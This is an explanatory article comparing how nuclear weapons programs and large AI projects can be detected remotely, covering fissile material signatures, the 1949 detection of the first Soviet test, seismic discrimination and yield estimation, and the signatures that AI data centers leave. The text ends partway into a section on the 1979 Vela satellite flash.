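# Detecting nuclear weapons programs and AI projects by technical means

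## What nuclear programs and AI projects leave for others to see

Making a nuclear weapon takes mines, factories, reactors and laboratories, and most of these leave physical traces, called signatures, that outsiders can detect. A reactor warms the river that cools it. A plant that extracts plutonium releases a radioactive gas, and an underground test shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away. Governments have looked for the signatures of each other's nuclear programs since the 1940s, with aircraft, seismometers and later satellites. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also take measurements on the ground. In the 2020s researchers began to apply some of the same methods to large artificial intelligence (AI) projects, which depend on big buildings that use a lot of electricity.

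National technical means are a state's own remote sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union used the term in their 1972 arms control agreements, SALT I, which they meant to verify without on-site inspections. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* says it was a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites. In the Interim Agreement, each side also agreed not to interfere with the other's sensors or impede them by deliberate concealment, although neither had to change its ordinary construction practices (excerpted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The term now also covers seismometers, radars and air samplers.

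### Fissile material and the two routes to it

To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The nuclei of a fissile isotope split when they absorb a neutron of any energy and release more neutrons, which lets a chain reaction sustain itself.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Today this is mostly done with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas fast enough to push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outward. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so operators pass the gas through many in a row. Fuel for the most common power reactors has 2 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent, and weapon designers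 prefer more than 80 percent.

The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Fuel left in too long builds up other plutonium isotopes that make a weapon harder to design, so a weapons program removes the fuel early. Workers then chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium chemically. This step, called reprocessing, needs heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive.

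Producing the nuclear material is the hardest and most expensive part of a weapons program, according to *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. Even so, an open program with a small reactor and a primitive reprocessing plant, enough for about one bomb a year, might have cost as little as $120 million to $300 million in 1992 dollars, and a secret one would have cost more. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). For these reasons, IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of declarations, measurements and inspections, center on these materials.

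The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot exclude that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (about 28 kilograms of metal at 90 percent enrichment), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20 percent. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, corrects the common mistake of treating them as the minimum for a bomb. They also differ from the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement. A bare sphere of plutonium-239 becomes critical at 11 kilograms, but a thick uranium shell that reflects neutrons back lowers this to 5 kilograms. Compression lowers it further,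 because critical mass is inversely proportional to the square of density, so doubling the density cuts the material needed to a quarter.

Time matters as well as quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components, one to three months if the material were still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months if it had only low-enriched uranium.

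### Signatures of a nuclear program

Every stage of a nuclear weapons program, from mining to deployment, can produce signatures, but the Office of Technology Assessment cautioned that only a few point fairly unambiguously to weapons. Mine pits, waste heaps and ore mills, for example, are clearly visible in satellite images, but they indicate only that the state has uranium.

Enrichment is hard to spot from a distance. Older methods such as gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, use so much energy that a plant making material for ten bombs a year might be detectable by its heat. Centrifuges use far less, so to recognize a small centrifuge plant, a collector has to get close enough to record its acoustic or radio noise, or to sample soil, water or dust for uranium with an unnatural share of uranium-235. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that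 such sampling can greatly improve the detection of undeclared work at known sites and significantly raise the chance of locating an undeclared facility, meaning one that a state was required to report but did not. Purchases abroad are another lead, such as orders for maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in some centrifuges.

The plutonium route is easier to detect. A reactor with 40 to 50 megawatts of thermal power can make enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year, and an overhead infrared sensor should be able to spot it if it is above ground and away from heavy industry. If the reactor's heat is discharged into a modest river, a temperature rise of 0.1 °C is enough to detect it. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive noble gas that forms in the fuel. Measurements at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina suggested that a detector could pick up krypton-85 from even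 a small facility at ten kilometers or more.

Weapon design needs little space, but engineers developing an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze a fissile core, generally have to test the explosives many times. Satellites may photograph the firing stands and bunkers used for these tests. If the engineers use ordinary uranium in place of the fissile core, burning fragments fly off as bright streamers and leave uranium dust. But armies also use uranium in antitank munitions, so a conventional weapons program can leave the same traces.

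A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide. Above ground, it produces a characteristic double flash of light that satellites detect. Underground, it sends out seismic waves, and radioactive gas may seep or burst from the test site. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that existing seismic networks and other sensors made a test above 10 kilotons (the energy of 10,000 tons of TNT) very difficult to hide in almost any region. But a state can do without a test, because a competent designer can have high confidence in a simple, untested fission bomb.

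Once a state has nuclear weapons, outsiders may notice guarded storage sites, special handling exercises, or bomber training flights that include an unusual escape maneuver. A state with only a few weapons can avoid most of this activity by keeping them in pieces at several places, outside its regular forces.

### Signatures of an AI project

A present-day AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers produce the weights through training, in which chips process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the outputs. Inference means running the finished model, whether for customers or the developer's own staff. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file, and storing a copy doesn't require a dedicated building.

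The chips that do the work are easier to monitor, and for this reason among others the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, counts computing power among the most promising things to verify. "Compute", the usual short word for it, has two meanings. It can be the total number of operations that a task uses, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or the capacity of a stock of chips. Because chips differ, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), from a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip:

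H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Compute can mean either this capacity or the total operations chips perform over time. An H100 peaks at roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at an assumed 40 percent of peak would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. H100-equivalents are a rougher guide for inference, where memory and the links between chips also matter, and Epoch AI published a separate index for inference in November 2026.

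An AI project first leaves evidence when it buys chips. Satellites cannot count chips inside crates or server halls, so analysts rely on sales figures, customs data and company disclosures. The supply chain is narrow, with one company, TSMC, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Baker suggests inspecting these chips under an AI treaty, much as the IAEA inspects fissile material.

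The most visible part of an AI project is the data center that houses its chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling equipment to estimate IT power, the electricity the computers themselves draw. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. They expect their estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

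Construction is easier to follow than operation. In April 2025 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the announcement with an image from earlier that month, in which part of the site still had no foundations. The steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August.

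Supplying power to a large AI data center also leaves visible signs, because a one-gigawatt site draws as much electricity as around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At Colossus, a data center xAI built in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists inferred from the size of a new substation that it would supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the local utility's figures. Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, but xAI had permits for 15.

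Ordinary pictures reveal much less once the chips are running. Thermal cameras can help establish that a data center is operating, but the heat does not show whether it is running training, experiments or inference, which can all take place in the same halls. People familiar with the project were the source for TechNode's (2026) report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference, with no current plans to train on them. Ownership is not a reliable guide to a data center's use either, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies.

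A developer may then use a new model internally, for example to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside knows it exists. From a distance, this use is again detectable only as heat and electricity consumption. Once the developer offers the model as a service or publishes its weights, outsiders know it exists and can test it directly.

The table follows each chain in its own order. Entries in the same row are not equivalents.

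| Nuclear stage | Signature | Sensor | AI stage | Signature | Sensor or other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Pits, waste heaps, ore mills | Imaging satellites | Chips | Orders, shipments, sales | Trade and company records |
| Enrichment | Heat from older plants; altered uranium in dust, soil or water; noise at close range | Infrared sensors; environmental samples; acoustic and radio receivers | Data center | Large halls, cooling units, backup generators | Imaging satellites, aircraft |
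| Reactor and reprocessing | Heat, warmed river water; krypton-85 | Infrared sensors; air samplers | Power supply | Substations, power lines, gas turbines | Imaging satellites, aircraft, permits |
| Weapon design | Firing stands, explosive tests, uranium dust | Imaging satellites; ground samples | Training | Heat, electricity use | Thermal cameras; power meters, given access |
| Test | Double flash, seismic waves, radioactive gas | Satellite flash detectors; seismometers; air samplers | Internal use | Heat, electricity use | Thermal cameras; power meters, given access |
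| Deployment | Guarded storage, exercises, training flights | Imaging satellites | Release | Public service or downloadable weights | Direct testing of the model |

### Misses and false alarms

Analysts who work from signatures can miss a real program or raise a false alarm where there is none. Iraq became the standard example of both errors. Outsiders missed the extent of its program until 1991, and in 2003 they believed in a program that did not exist.

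False alarms are hard to avoid when the thing sought is rare. Suppose that a country has 10,000 large industrial sites and that ten of them hide an enrichment plant. A sensor flags 90 percent of the hidden plants and, by mistake, 5 percent of the ordinary sites. It will flag nine of the ten plants, along with about 500 of the 9,990 ordinary sites. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

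(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 percent, even though the sensor classifies 95 percent of all sites correctly. Ordinary sites outnumber the hidden plants by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them swamps the real finds. For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, the sensor could flag no more than about one ordinary site in 1,100.

Analysts can set a stricter threshold, which causes more misses, or check each alarm with a different sensor. If the second sensor has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, about eight hidden plants and 25 ordinary sites will set off both. Adding a third such sensor leaves roughly seven plants and one ordinary site, so most of the remaining alarms are real, but three of the ten plants have been missed. Two instruments that both respond to heat would not err independently, because both would raise a false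 alarm over the same steelworks.

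## The first Soviet test in 1949: air sampling

The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear weapon on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan, without announcing it. Five days later an American weather plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive dust from the explosion, and on 23 September President Harry Truman made the news public. American intelligence called the test Joe-1, after Stalin. Only the United States had tested nuclear weapons before, so nobody had needed to detect a test without knowing its date and place in advance.

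### A network with nothing to detect

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former banker, joined the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford (1996), in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, recall that within a week he asked whether anyone was watching for a Soviet test, and nobody was. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed its laboratory, thought the Soviets were a decade away from a bomb. Naval Intelligence estimated that they could have one by 1952 at the earliest.

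Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts how Strauss won over James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy. Strauss warned that if the armed services would not monitor for atomic explosions, the AEC would have to ask Congress for money to buy planes, and Congress would learn that nobody had been doing so. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Air Forces to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Two days later they became the independent US Air Force, which set up a secret office for this, AFOAT-1 (Air Force Office of Atomic Energy-1).

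The office could listen for the sound of an explosion, record its tremor in the ground, or collect its debris. Oppenheimer dismissed the idea of collecting debris from a thousand miles away because he expected a bomb exploded at high altitude to leave particles too few and too small to catch. But in March 1948 Frederick Henriques, chief scientist at the young radiation-instrument company Tracerlab, calculated that the vaporized bomb would condense into larger particles as it cooled.

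In the spring of 1948, the United States tried out every detection method during Operation Sandstone, a series of nuclear tests in the Pacific. *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009) describes mostly terrible results. Seismometers more than about 800 kilometers away did not register even the largest shot, of 49 kilotons. Acoustic sensors detected that shot at 2,700 kilometers but an 18-kiloton shot at only 1,600, much too short a range for the Soviet interior. Two Army teams watched the moon through telescopes for a reflected flash. But filters on a plane flying from the Azores, about halfway around the world, caught debris.

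By April 1949, B-29 weather planes were flying daily from Alaska, one to the North Pole and back and another to Japan, across the path of air moving east from the Soviet Union. Each carried a sheet of filter paper outside the fuselage. Northrup and Rock, in a 1966 article in the CIA's classified journal, write that the crews had to depressurize the plane every three hours to change the paper but did not know its purpose. After each flight, technicians measured the paper's radioactivity with a Geiger counter. At first a reading of 100 counts per minute set off an alert, but AFOAT-1 lowered the threshold to 50 on 1 August 1949.

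The network raised 111 alerts before Joe-1, all with natural causes such as volcanic eruptions, earthquakes and ordinary swings in background radioactivity. Some planes also kept coming back radioactive until someone realized they had flown too close to the American tests.

The Geiger counter was only a first screen before a much more specific test. Tracerlab's chemists could check the filter for fresh fission products, the fragments of recently split uranium or plutonium nuclei. Volcanic dust can be radioactive, but it does not contain these fragments. A false alarm therefore meant some extra laboratory work, which gave the chemists practice.

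The Navy had a cheaper program, Project Rainbarrel. Rain washes dust out of the air, so Navy scientists collected rainwater from aluminum roofs of about 90 square meters in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska. They added aluminum sulfate, which waterworks use to make dirt clump together and sink, and searched the sludge for fission products. The roofs had to be new because scrubbing an old one didn't work. According to Friedman and colleagues, janitors scrubbed the roof of the Navy's chemistry building, but the next rain still ran off full of fission products that the roof had absorbed from American tests.

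### Alert No. 112

On 3 September 1949 a WB-29, the weather version of the B-29, flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. One filter, exposed for three hours at about 5,500 meters, gave 85 counts per minute, and a second gave 153. The first filter would not have set off an alert under the threshold in force until the end of July.

The second filter took three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, California. Meanwhile, technicians in Alaska repeatedly measured the first one, and AFOAT-1's staff in Washington plotted how fast its radioactivity fell. The curve looked more and more like that of fresh fission products. A chart from the previous day's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test.

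The Air Force sent up more planes to find the rest of the cloud. On 5 September a plane from Guam recorded 1,000 counts per minute. By 16 September crews had flown 92 special missions in places as far apart as Guam, the North Pole and the British Isles. They had collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute.

Tracerlab telephoned Washington at 3:30 a.m. on 7 September to report barium and cerium on the filters, and called again before nine to report molybdenum. All three are fission products, and Gordin writes that the levels were far too high for a natural event. The CIA remained cautious. Its director's 9 September report to Truman, *Report of Surveillance* (Hillenkoetter, 1949), listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, volcanic activity, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, or waste or an explosion at a Soviet bomb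 plant. It also reported volcanic activity in the north Japanese islands on 2 September.

By then the cloud had crossed North America. On 10 September American officials told the British that it was about to pass north of Scotland, and British planes sampled it. Their filters collected up to 20 times as much radioactivity as they had from any of the Sandstone tests. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September, so without the warning Britain could have missed important evidence, according to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records of the case for the National Security Archive, a research group.

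The Navy's air monitor in Washington gave a positive reading on 10 September, and rain followed on the 13th. Rain samples from Kodiak were even more radioactive, with tens of thousands of counts per minute. AFOAT-1 also sent debris to Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first American bombs, for an independent check. Chemists there agreed that most of the radioactivity came from fission products, probably no more than a month old.

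Meanwhile, a panel that had been reviewing the program since the spring recommended cutting its budget, and the Defense Department's Research and Development Board ordered a halt to further spending. AFOAT-1 persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed military research during the war, then chaired a group of scientists, including Oppenheimer, that reviewed the American and British evidence. On 20 September the group endorsed the conclusion that the Soviets had exploded a bomb. Truman's statement three days later mentioned only "an atomic explosion". Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Semipalatinsk Then and Now* that the wording was vague because Truman apparently never quite believed the Soviets had a real, working bomb.

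### Dating an explosion from its debris

When a heavy nucleus splits, it usually breaks into two unequal fragments. Over many fissions these form a known mixture of isotopes, most of them radioactive, and each isotope decays at its own rate. After a time t, the fraction of an isotope that remains is

2^(−t/T)

where T is its half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. One isotope is not enough to date the explosion, because the chemists do not know how much of the debris landed on the filter. The ratio of two isotopes avoids this problem as long as the filter catches the same tiny fraction of both.

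Take molybdenum-99, with a half-life of about 2.75 days, and barium-140, with about 12.75 days. Tracerlab found both. Fission produces them in roughly equal numbers, so assume that they start out exactly equal. After t days their ratio is

molybdenum-99 ÷ barium-140 = 2^(−t/2.75) ÷ 2^(−t/12.75) ≈ 2^(−t/3.5)

The ratio therefore halves about every 3.5 days. Suppose that on 12 September a chemist finds one atom of molybdenum-99 for every 16 atoms of barium-140. Reaching one sixteenth takes four halvings, or 14 days, so the explosion took place on 29 August. Chemists count decays rather than atoms, but they can calculate the ratio of atoms by multiplying each isotope's decay rate by its half-life.

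Another pair of isotopes provides a check. Zirconium-95 has a half-life of about 64 days, so in the same 14 days the ratio of barium-140 to zirconium-95 should fall to about 54 percent of its starting value. In debris from a reactor, the two pairs would give different dates, because fission in a reactor goes on for months and long-lived isotopes accumulate. Tracerlab's chemists called the dates "radioactive birthdays", and the material could have come from a bomb only if all of them agreed.

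Real samples are harder to date, partly because different elements condense at different temperatures and can separate in the cloud. The Navy could conclude from its rainwater only that the explosion was probably no earlier than 24 August. AFOAT-1 gave a range of 27 to 30 August. *Invention & Technology* credits Tracerlab with a far more exact estimate of midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, only an hour before the actual explosion. If Tracerlab did report this, AFOAT-1 did not rely on it. AFOAT-1 settled on 27 August after adding the weather data, and Gordin writes that the Americans accepted that date until the mid-1950s.

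### The type of bomb and the place

Plutonium-239 and uranium-235 split into somewhat different mixtures of fragments. Ruthenium-106, for example, is roughly ten times as common among the fragments of plutonium as among those of uranium. Chemists can therefore tell from the mixture which material underwent most of the fission.

The filters also held neptunium-239, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Tracerlab needed a reference sample to measure it properly, so Los Alamos irradiated one over the weekend of 10 September. The measurement showed that the bomb also contained natural uranium. AFOAT-1 concluded that it had a plutonium core inside a uranium tamper, a heavy shell that holds the core together slightly longer while it explodes. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had the same arrangement.

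Navy chemists later separated a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak rain, so little that it gave only about ten counts per minute. Its mixture of isotopes pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident, according to Northrup and Rock.

Finding the test site was harder. Analysts with the US Weather Bureau started from the points where planes had met the cloud and traced the air backward. They had no reliable wind measurements for the first few days of the cloud's journey, because the Soviet Union did not release them. They used the geostrophic wind, a theoretical wind calculated from the earth's rotation and differences in air pressure, which can be wrong by 25 percent in either direction. At a wind speed of 50 kilometers an hour, that error adds up to 900 kilometers in three days. A two-day mistake in the date of the test would shift the starting point even more, by 2,400 kilometers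 at the same speed.

The analysts mapped the probability that the test had taken place in each region, across almost the whole width of the Soviet Union. They were right about the country, but Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* notes that AFOAT-1 ranked the area of the actual test site as less likely than others.

The Army's acoustic records eventually revealed the test's location. A first search had found nothing, but a detailed re-examination turned up weak signals at two stations, probably because analysts now knew which days to search. The signals placed the test at Semipalatinsk at 01:00 Greenwich time, with a yield of about 20 kilotons.

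### The failed forecasts

American intelligence had not expected a Soviet test so soon. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which "became more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it called mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. On 20 September, after the debris had been analyzed and three days before Truman announced the test, it again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

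The main mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, but prewar geological surveys had suggested that they had little ore of their own, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore. The CIA had a strong clue from an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear program, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

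In June 1947 the analysts worked out that this much calcium implied two large plutonium reactors. They set the inference aside because they estimated that the Soviets did not have enough ore to supply the reactors. They also assumed that Soviet spies had gained nothing useful from the American bomb project.

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the forecast had been off by only "a few months". This was true only of the earliest possible date, and the committee's chairman read out the estimate that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Strauss and AFOAT-1 had not waited for the forecast dates. A detection network scheduled to be ready by mid-1953 would have missed Joe-1.

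### What the debris could not show

A nuclear test in the open air spreads evidence across borders, unlike any step in AI development, but the evidence concerns only the bomb that exploded. In September 1949 the Americans could not tell whether Joe-1 was the first Soviet test. The debris also could not show how many more bombs the Soviets had or how quickly they were making plutonium. In October the Air Force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States. Burr judges that this estimate had little basis in fact, since the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity only in 1953.

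To follow plutonium production, AFOAT-1 turned to krypton-85, a gas that reprocessing releases. It decays slowly and hardly reacts with anything, so it builds up in the atmosphere. In principle, analysts could estimate the world total, subtract what Western plants had released and attribute the rest to the Soviet Union. A memorandum of March 1951, which Northrup co-wrote, discusses how hard it was to find out how much the other countries had released. Britain and Canada could share their figures, but the French program later complicated the calculation. AFOAT-1's scientists also did not know how evenly the gas spread through the air.

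In its preliminary debris analysis of the second Soviet test, in September 1951, AFOAT-1 dated the explosion a day off and missed the uranium-235 in the weapon. But its acoustic stations located the explosion much more precisely than the weather maps had located Joe-1.

Stalin had not known that the Americans were sampling the air. The Soviets learned of it in 1949 from Kim Philby, their agent in the British embassy in Washington, but they still could not conceal tests in the atmosphere. Filters on planes lost much of their value only after the 1963 test ban, when both countries moved their tests underground. A well-contained underground explosion releases at most some radioactive gas.

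## Nuclear tests after 1957: seismometers, xenon and satellite flash detectors

On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton nuclear device in a tunnel under a mesa in Nevada. Engineers had designed this test, Rainier, to keep all its debris underground, so it left no cloud for a plane to sample. But a seismometer in Fairbanks, Alaska, some 3,700 kilometers away, recorded the shaking.

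Thousands of earthquakes a year shake the ground about as strongly as a small nuclear explosion. According to the record that Burr published, American officials told the Canadian government five months before the Rainier test that the Air Force's detection network had trouble in regions with many earthquakes and could estimate yields only to within a factor of two. They still expected the network to force the Soviets into "elaborate efforts to avoid detection".

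### The Geneva experts of 1958

In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They proposed a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which they expected to recognize about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain suspicious, and inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

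The 1958 Geneva report relied on data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. That October the United States set off several more in Nevada, and their seismic signals were weaker than the report had assumed. A given signal therefore implied a larger bomb, and about twice as many earthquakes could be mistaken for a 5-kiloton test. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans had revised the figures to justify demanding more inspections. By 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year, with Britain, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

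The dispute turned seismology from a small academic field into a military priority. In 1959 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research program, and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, set one up called Vela Uniform. It paid for university research and for about 120 standardized stations around the world, whose records were open to any scientist. Earth scientists used the records to map earthquakes far more precisely, and the maps became important evidence for plate tectonics.

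### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Depth can rule out an explosion, because many earthquakes start 30 kilometers down or deeper and nobody can place a bomb there. To measure depth, seismologists compare the first wave that reaches a distant station with an echo that traveled up from the source and bounced off the surface. At a wave speed of 6 kilometers per second, the echo from a source 30 kilometers deep arrives about ten seconds after the first wave. For a bomb 750 meters down, the delay is less than half a second, and the two waves blur together. Many earthquakes are also shallow, so a shallow source could be either an earthquake or an explosion.

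The direction of the ground's first movement also helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward on all sides, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others. A clear downward first movement at even one station therefore points to an earthquake. But when the signal is weak, background noise often hides the first movement.

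The most reliable way to tell larger explosions from earthquakes is to compare two magnitudes. Seismologists calculate the body-wave magnitude from waves that pass through the earth's interior with periods of about one second, and the surface-wave magnitude from waves that travel along the surface with periods of about 20 seconds. An explosion is small and brief, so it generates weaker surface waves than an earthquake, which releases its energy along a fault that may be kilometers long. At a body-wave magnitude of 5, an earthquake commonly has a surface-wave magnitude of 4.5 or more, while an explosion has a surface-wave magnitude near 4. The first two North Korean tests fell close to the earthquake range on this measure, and seismologists later moved the dividing line.

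Small explosions produce surface waves too weak to measure, so analysts use stations within one or two thousand kilometers to compare compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, with shear waves, which move it sideways. Explosions usually produce relatively weak shear waves. Recordings of earlier events from the same place also help. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from this magnitude 4.8 event, near China's Lop Nur test site, resembled those of past earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

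### Hiding a test in a cavity

In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation described a way to hide an underground nuclear test from seismometers. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently displaces the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. This keeps the pressure on the walls low enough that the rock gives slightly and springs back, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this method, called decoupling, could make an explosion look up to 300 times smaller.

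The United States tested whether exploding a device in a cavity would muffle its seismic signal. A 5.3-kiloton explosion in 1964 left a cavity in a salt dome in Mississippi, and in 1966 engineers exploded a 380-ton device inside it. The cavity reduced the apparent yield by a factor of about 70. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies in which 70 was still the largest reduction on record. According to the report, the factor would probably be only 20 to 40 in harder rock. Long, tunnel-like cavities work less well than round ones, and have reduced the apparent yield of chemical explosions by a factor of about 5 to 10.

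Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that the cavity for a one-kiloton test must be about 20 meters in radius. That means excavating about 33,500 cubic meters, or nearly 90,000 tonnes, of hard rock, and the volume grows in proportion to the yield. In salt, engineers can wash the cavity out with water, but must then dispose of the brine. Kitov also warns that radioactive gas may escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers did not detect.

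The tester cannot be sure in advance how well the cavity will muffle the explosion. Suppose engineers expect it to reduce the seismic signal of a 5-kiloton bomb by a factor of 70. Distant stations should then record the equivalent of about 70 tons. If the cavity is misshapen and reduces the signal by only a factor of 7, they will record the equivalent of about 700 tons, which today's global network should be able to identify.

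### Magnitude, yield and the 150-kiloton limit

Seismologists estimate an underground explosion's yield from its body-wave magnitude. A common formula is

magnitude = k + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

where k depends on the test site. Take the North Korean test of 3 September 2017. In NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, the Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests gives it a magnitude of 6.1. North Korea had published no reliable yields from which to work out k, so NORSAR borrowed a value of 4.3 from the Soviet test site on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. The calculation is then

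log₁₀(yield) = (6.1 − 4.3) ÷ 0.75 = 2.4, so the yield is about 250 kilotons

The value of k depends partly on the rock around the bomb, because hard or water-saturated rock passes on more of the energy than dry, porous rock does. It also depends on the deeper rock under the site. Nevada lies over hot rock that weakens the waves, and k is about 4.05 for its hard-rock tests. The old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk carries waves well, and k there is about 4.45. A magnitude of 6.1 would therefore mean about 540 kilotons in Nevada but only about 160 at Semipalatinsk.

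An error in the magnitude matters just as much. The US Geological Survey measured 6.3 for the 2017 test, which with NORSAR's k gives about 460 kilotons. Early estimates were much lower, at 50 to 60 kilotons from South Korea's weather agency, according to CSIS's *North Korea Conducts 6th Nuclear Test*. A few days later the test-ban treaty organization gave a range of 100 to 600 kilotons, according to the Oklahoma public radio station KGOU (2017). *Yield estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy model* (Chaves, Lay and Voytan, 2018) modeled the waves in more detail and arrived at 230 kilotons, give or take 50. That figure still assumes a depth of 750 meters, a wide zone of damaged rock above the bomb, and a particular loss of energy as the waves travel.

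During the Cold War, the difference between Nevada and Semipalatinsk led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty took effect only in 1990, and Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, writes that each side carried out about 300 more underground tests in the meantime. The Reagan administration said that the Soviets had probably broken the limit several times.

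With the values above, a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula would calculate a yield of more than 500 kilotons. Government analysts did correct for the difference, but outside seismologists such as Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued that they corrected too little. The administration could answer that the Soviets had never supplied reliable yields. Measurements also scatter, so some tests would have appeared to exceed the limit even if all of them had been legal.

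In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. American technicians ran a cable down a hole next to the Soviet bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the technicians could calculate the yield from its speed through the rock, without any assumption about distant seismic waves. The results supported the larger correction. That year the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests as a group were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

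### The flash of 22 September 1979

To check the 1963 ban, the United States also had to watch the air, the oceans and space. It installed air filters in some of its embassies, not always with the host government's consent, as Burr's documents show. It also launched the Vela satellites, which carried optical sensors called bhangmeters.

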